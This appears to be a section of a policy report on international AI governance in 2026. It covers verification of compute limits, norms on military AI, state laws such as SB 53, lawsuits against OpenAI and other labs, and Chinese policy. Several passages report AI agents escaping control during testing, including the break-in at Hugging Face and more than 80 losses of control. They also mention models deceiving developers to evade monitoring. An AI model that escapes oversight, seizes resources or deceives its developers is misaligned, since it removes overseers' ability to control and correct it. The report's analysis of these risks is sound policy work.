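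Satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mainly because of their cooling equipment. Smaller sites may look like any other building, and AI developers keep finding ways to do more with less computing power. If training a dangerous system took 10,000 chips today and better methods cut this to 1,000, the site would need only about one megawatt, and satellites might miss it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites would fail before the other kinds of checking. They considered only technical feasibility and left out consumer chips and political obstacles, so a real agreement would be harder to verify than their analysis suggests.

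States might also make an effort to hide chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines the seabed as a hiding place but says it is unclear whether anyone could build underwater sites large enough to train frontier models.

Ideas are much harder to detect than buildings. A researcher can test some new methods on a few chips and carry the results abroad in their head. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on research, including ways to uncover secret projects and monitor high-risk organisations. Some of these checks would intrude on researchers' privacy. A ban on recursive self-improvement would depend heavily on such checks because it would restrict research itself.

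Counting chips also shows only how much computing power a state has, not whether the systems it builds are dangerous. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast this with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 from a permitted missile that looked the same from outside, which they did by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No instrument can similarly distinguish dangerous AI models from safe ones. Researchers are learning to interpret what happens inside models, but they cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

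Governments could limit only what they can detect, as they did in 1963 when they left underground tests out of the test ban. The equivalent for AI would be a limit on very large training runs. But the computing power needed for a given level of AI keeps falling, so training runs at that level become harder to detect each year, which is not true of underground explosions. A limit that inspectors could check when governments signed the agreement might soon be too high to stop the systems it was meant to stop.

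### Military uses or development

On 13 July 2026, Pugwash brought 20 specialists to Rome to discuss what nuclear arms control could teach AI governance. According to Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), arms control models are useful but cannot be transferred directly, because AI has many uses and private companies do much of the development. The report favours several layers of targeted rules over a single treaty, and recommends that the rules cover weapons and other applications of AI rather than all development. Pugwash presents these conclusions as a range of views, not a consensus.

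The workshop report urges governments to agree on basic norms even before they can verify them, starting with a rule that AI must never make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. A nuclear power would give up very little by accepting this rule, since few leaders want to hand that decision to a machine, but compliance would be very hard to check. The report warns that a person who approves an AI system's recommendation may have only nominal control if the system has chosen what information to show and left no time to think. An inspector would need to know how well that person understood the system and whether they could realistically have rejected its recommendation.

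Fujimoto and Benz also want to concentrate on military AI, but suspect it may be too early for arms control. They point to confidence-building measures, through which Cold War rivals shared information without accepting limits. The channel the United States and China set up for AI incidents is one such measure.

The case for limiting the development of AI, as well as its use, is that a system may escape human control during training or testing, before rules on its use apply. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a company's test, so no rule on military AI would have applied to them. A finished model is also easy to copy. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026), written by the organisers of a new initiative, makes a related argument about timing, calling on governments, companies and experts to shape AI together before today's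 choices become constraints. Three days after the Rome workshop, the laureates at the assembly Pugwash had helped organise asked for limits on self-improving AI, which rules on military uses would not cover.

Limits on AI development would require states to give up far more than rules on nuclear command would, because the limits would hold back medicine and business along with the dangerous uses. But the limits would be easier to check as long as training dangerous systems takes thousands of chips. So far the American and Chinese governments have chosen the less demanding option, pledging to keep people involved in military decisions.

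Seven of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's study include a register of where AI chips are. Such a register would cost less than a limit on development and be easier to check than a rule on military use. *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures* (Barrett et al., 2024) recommends narrow, binding climate agreements modelled on the ozone treaty, and a chip register would suit that approach. A register would not make AI safer by itself, but if governments started one now, fewer chips would be missing from it when they wanted to agree on limits. Their armed forces might still object, because a register would show each side how much computing power the other has.

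## Which ways around a hostile government are open to AI advocates

Even a measure as modest as a register of AI chips would need the Trump administration's agreement. Scientists in earlier campaigns got around unwilling governments with help from sympathetic officials, frightened voters, local lawmakers, judges and scientists in the rival power. AI advocates have some access to each of these groups, and can also work with governments that are willing to act without the United States.

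### Officials and members of Congress

The ozone scientists had allies at the State Department and the EPA who wanted a treaty. AI scientists lost most of their allies in government when Biden left office. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American AI safety institute, left in February 2025, four months before the administration renamed it and gave it new instructions. Among the advisers who now speak for Trump on AI, Michael Kratsios rejects global governance and David Sacks rejects the limits Amodei proposed.

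Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is the closest thing AI advocates have to an ally, because he negotiated the channel with China for AI incidents. But he also calls American companies' lead the best defence against Chinese models, so he may want to prevent misunderstandings with China and still see no reason to slow down.

Trump himself seems less settled on AI than his speeches suggest. *Trump on superintelligence*, by the blogger jacquesthibs (2026), reports that he spoke of "joint guardrails" the day after he met Xi in November 2026. It also quotes his remark that the technology "may be too super". Reagan overruled part of his cabinet on the ozone treaty, but two agencies had given him a detailed position to approve. No department is known to be preparing anything similar for AI.

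AI advocates have more allies in Congress. By September 2026, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote the industry, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The most restrictive came from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar and has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI, according to the magazine Reason.

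In 1987 Senate bills to cut CFCs helped the chief American negotiator because he already wanted a treaty. A bill that the president opposes gives advocates less leverage, since he can veto it and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds majority in each chamber. From January 2027 a Democratic Congress will be able to summon AI executives, demand documents and attach conditions to government spending. These powers could reveal evidence that the companies have kept private, even if no bill passes.

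### Voters

Advocates can point to broad public support for safety rules. In spring 2025, Gallup and a think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project, surveyed more than 3,000 American adults. Eighty per cent preferred that the government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, while 9 per cent preferred that it develop AI as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules.

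The question combined safety with data security, so some of the 80 per cent may have been thinking about privacy. Respondents said which policy they preferred, which does not show whether they would change their vote over it. The question was also asked before the incidents of 2026, which may have made people more worried.

Democrats won back control of Congress in the November 2026 elections, and *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that they stress the need to regulate AI. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, so the result alone is weak evidence that voters were thinking about AI. It matters more because Democrats now run the committees that write laws.

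Data centres may affect AI politics much as suburban missile sites affected the missile defence debate in the late 1960s. People can object to a data centre's size, noise or electricity use without believing that AI could end the world. If enough towns refused new sites, companies would have less computing power and development might slow down.

Advocates who ally with these residents could win concessions that make AI no safer, since a company can satisfy a town by building its own power station or moving to another state. Nixon could trade an unpopular missile system for Soviet limits, but Trump would make a similar trade over AI only if he wanted limits on China more than he wanted American companies to stay ahead.

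### States that legislate first

In 1977, Cambridge, Massachusetts, made federal safety guidelines for recombinant DNA mandatory within the city. American states have had to write their own AI rules because there are no comparable federal rules to adopt. Three large states have passed laws on frontier developers.

| Law | Takes effect | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
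| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 |

The three laws, which the news site The Paypers summarised in November 2026, mostly make companies disclose what they are doing. The law firm Morrison Foerster reported that Illinois was the first state to require yearly audits. None of the laws limits how capable a model may be, and each company largely writes its own safety framework.

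The break-in at Hugging Face exposed a weakness in California's SB 53. The law counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury, and nobody is known to have been hurt. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developers to evade monitoring, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company could therefore argue that it did not have to report an escape like the one in July.

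States still have unusual power over AI because of where the companies are. Oregon could stop shops from selling CFC aerosols, but it had no authority over DuPont's factories elsewhere. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California, so one state can regulate how they develop models as well as how they sell them.

Republicans in Washington have tried several times to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Republicans sought support for another version that November, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later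 that month.

In the most serious attempt to override state laws on AI development, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft in June 2026 that would do so for three years. In return, the 269-page draft would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, reports that it would also write existing federal AI programmes into law.

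House Democrats rejected the draft federal AI law within hours. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. But the draft's twice-yearly audits, starting soon, might have been worth more to advocates than Illinois's yearly audits, which start in 2028. The choice between them depended on whether advocates trusted the Trump administration to enforce a federal law, and most had little reason to.

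State laws may have their greatest effect by making AI companies want a federal law. Companies that face different deadlines and audits in each state have a reason to ask Congress for a single standard, much as DuPont came to prefer a treaty to limits that applied only in the United States. The elections gave Democrats more say over the terms of a federal standard. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that the elections could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

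### Two lawsuits in California

The 1984 ozone lawsuit relied on an act of Congress that already required the EPA to regulate. No federal law requires an agency to limit frontier AI, so plaintiffs in AI cases have instead sued the companies under general state laws.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known flaws. According to the complaint, the company missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

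The state accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices for misleading the public about its safeguards. It also accuses the company of creating a public nuisance, which means interfering with rights that a whole community shares. This approach avoids the dispute over extinction, because a judge can find that a company misdescribed its monitoring without deciding how likely AI is to permanently escape human control.

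OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that the company had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The argument about other laboratories may help OpenAI's reputation more than its legal defence, since their failures would not make its own statements accurate.

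The size of any fines would depend on how the court counts violations. California wants $2,500 from each of the two OpenAI entities for every violation, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI has admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of those incidents counted as one violation, the fines would total only about $400,000. If the court instead counted a million misled customers, they would total $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged practices and change how it tests models, which could matter more than a fine.

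The case may also produce evidence that scientists cannot get themselves. Bonta's office says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material and a few dozen redacted messages. Xinhua reports the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents. A court can order a company to hand over internal records, and if those records became public, outside researchers could study how often agents escape and why.

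Four days earlier, four non-profits had filed a much more ambitious suit, asking a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence among the practices the plaintiffs call unlawful.

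Much of their evidence consists of statements by the companies and their leaders. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, in which the company warned that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover. A company will find it hard to tell a judge that it did not mean such warnings, even though sceptics dismiss them as marketing.

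The non-profits face harder legal questions than Bonta does. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under California's unfair competition law have had to show that they lost money or property, a requirement that does not apply to the attorney general. The non-profits are also asking one judge to halt an industry because of a danger that experts dispute, and the judge may well decide that elected politicians should make that choice. The suit could even make executives more reluctant to warn the public, although companies that sell shares would still have to tell investors about serious risks.

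Judges know they may have to decide more than they would like. Law360's *Federal Bar Discussion Looks At Courts' Role In Regulating AI* reports that the chief judge of the federal court for Northern California asked whether Congress's "inability to pass laws" would leave AI regulation to the courts. Both suits are in state court, where the president has no control over the judge. Congress could still end them by overriding the state laws they depend on.

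### Scientists and leaders in China

Some Chinese scientists may be able to reach their leaders, as some Soviet scientists at Pugwash could. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) reported that senior officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the scientists' proposed red lines at its Beijing meeting in March 2024, though IDAIS has an interest in reporting a warm reception. In January 2026 the Communist Party's newspaper published a conversation about superintelligence with Zeng Yi, who had signed the first three statements (Peng and Zeng 2026, *为何全球关注超级人工智能*).

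The best evidence that the scientists influenced Chinese policy is a safety framework from September 2024, six months after the Beijing meeting. AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) explains that the framework, issued under the guidance of China's internet regulator, included loss of control for the first time. It warned that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power. The scientists' red lines also covered self-copying and power-seeking. This overlap suggests influence, but the same fears were common in Western research, which Chinese officials could read without meeting the scientists.

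The regulator expanded this warning in 2025. In May 2026 it issued guidelines under which developers must be able to detect and stop improper behaviour by AI agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Two months later Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control".

In mid-November 2026 an essay in Qiushi, the Party's theory journal, went further, warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs. The essay shows that Party members can now discuss extinction as a serious possibility, but it does not call for slower development and may express only the journal's own view.

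Other officials still regard the United States as the main danger. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models could threaten China's critical infrastructure. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), an opinion article in The Straits Times, reports that China also rejected Silicon Valley's "fearmongering" about human extinction that month. It argues that Beijing worries more about people using AI to tear society apart.

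Chinese companies have shown little sign of restraint either. The chief executive of Zhipu AI signed the Beijing statement, which opposed systems that can improve themselves autonomously. By November 2026 Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". The signature has not obviously changed the company's plans, though Zhipu might say that people will still supervise the process.

Meetings between the two countries' scientists have also become harder to arrange. In January 2025 the US government put Zhipu on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. Two months later it added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, whose chairman had also signed the statement. Published research is exempt from these controls, but sending a listed organisation an unpublished method for testing models could require a licence. Safety researchers therefore have to consider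 export law when discussing the technical details that might help most.

Travel is difficult too. In May 2025 the State Department said it would revoke the visas of Chinese students in "critical fields", although Trump later said he wanted hundreds of thousands of them to come. The Wall Street Journal had reported that spring that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The International Dialogues have met in Britain, China and Italy, but never in the United States.

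Even if the scientists persuaded Xi, Washington might not follow. American officials who oppose limits because China would ignore them ought to reconsider if China accepted inspections, but officials who want the United States to win would see a slower China as a chance to get further ahead. Trump's speeches sound more like the second position. Advocates who meet Chinese officials also risk reinforcing the administration's suspicion that China is behind international AI rules. Pugwash faced a similar suspicion when American critics called it a Communist front.

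### Acting without Washington

The Center on International Cooperation says governments are now working at three scales: coalitions of like-minded states, such as the group behind the Finnish and Norwegian declaration; the US–China channel; and slower UN processes.

International lawyers could give such a coalition arguments. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, argue that technology leaders' warnings require urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Koh was the State Department's chief lawyer under Barack Obama. A law journal article, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), goes further, arguing that states are already obliged to regulate AI because of its threat to humanity.

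The UN General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice whether that is true, and the United States could not veto the request. The Assembly asked the court about nuclear weapons, and in 1996 the court advised that using them would generally be illegal. It could not decide whether a state could lawfully use them when its survival was at stake. The nuclear powers kept their weapons. An opinion on AI would probably give campaigners and national courts something to cite without directly changing American policy.

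The main objection to all these efforts is that the most capable AI comes from the United States and China, so a coalition without them could only agree on rules for models that its members do not build. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed proposals made since 2023 and recommended a treaty under which states would regulate AI development above a set amount of computing power. National AI safety institutes would choose and revise that threshold. In a summary of their recommendations, *New AI safety treaty paper out*, they write that the treaty would need both the United States and China to be effective.

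Supporters of a coalition can reply that American companies want foreign customers. The Next Web reported that since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, wrote in early December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that has to change its model for Europe may find it cheaper to sell the same version everywhere.

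But market rules work best on products, and scientists worry about systems that a company has not yet released. Some lawyers argue that the European law exempts research and testing, which would include the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. A company could also use its most powerful models internally to build better ones and offer Europeans an older version. Members of the ozone treaty could refuse to buy CFCs, but Europe cannot put that kind of pressure on a company over models it doesn't sell.

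Countries that supply chips and chipmaking machines could influence AI development more directly, because no company can train a frontier model without this hardware. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea depend too much on American military support to cut off the United States, but they could ask their manufacturers to record every advanced chip or memory stack they produce and share the totals. Washington would have less reason to retaliate against this than against a cutoff, because American companies could still buy as many chips as before. From the totals, governments would know how many chips existed, but not where buyers had installed them.
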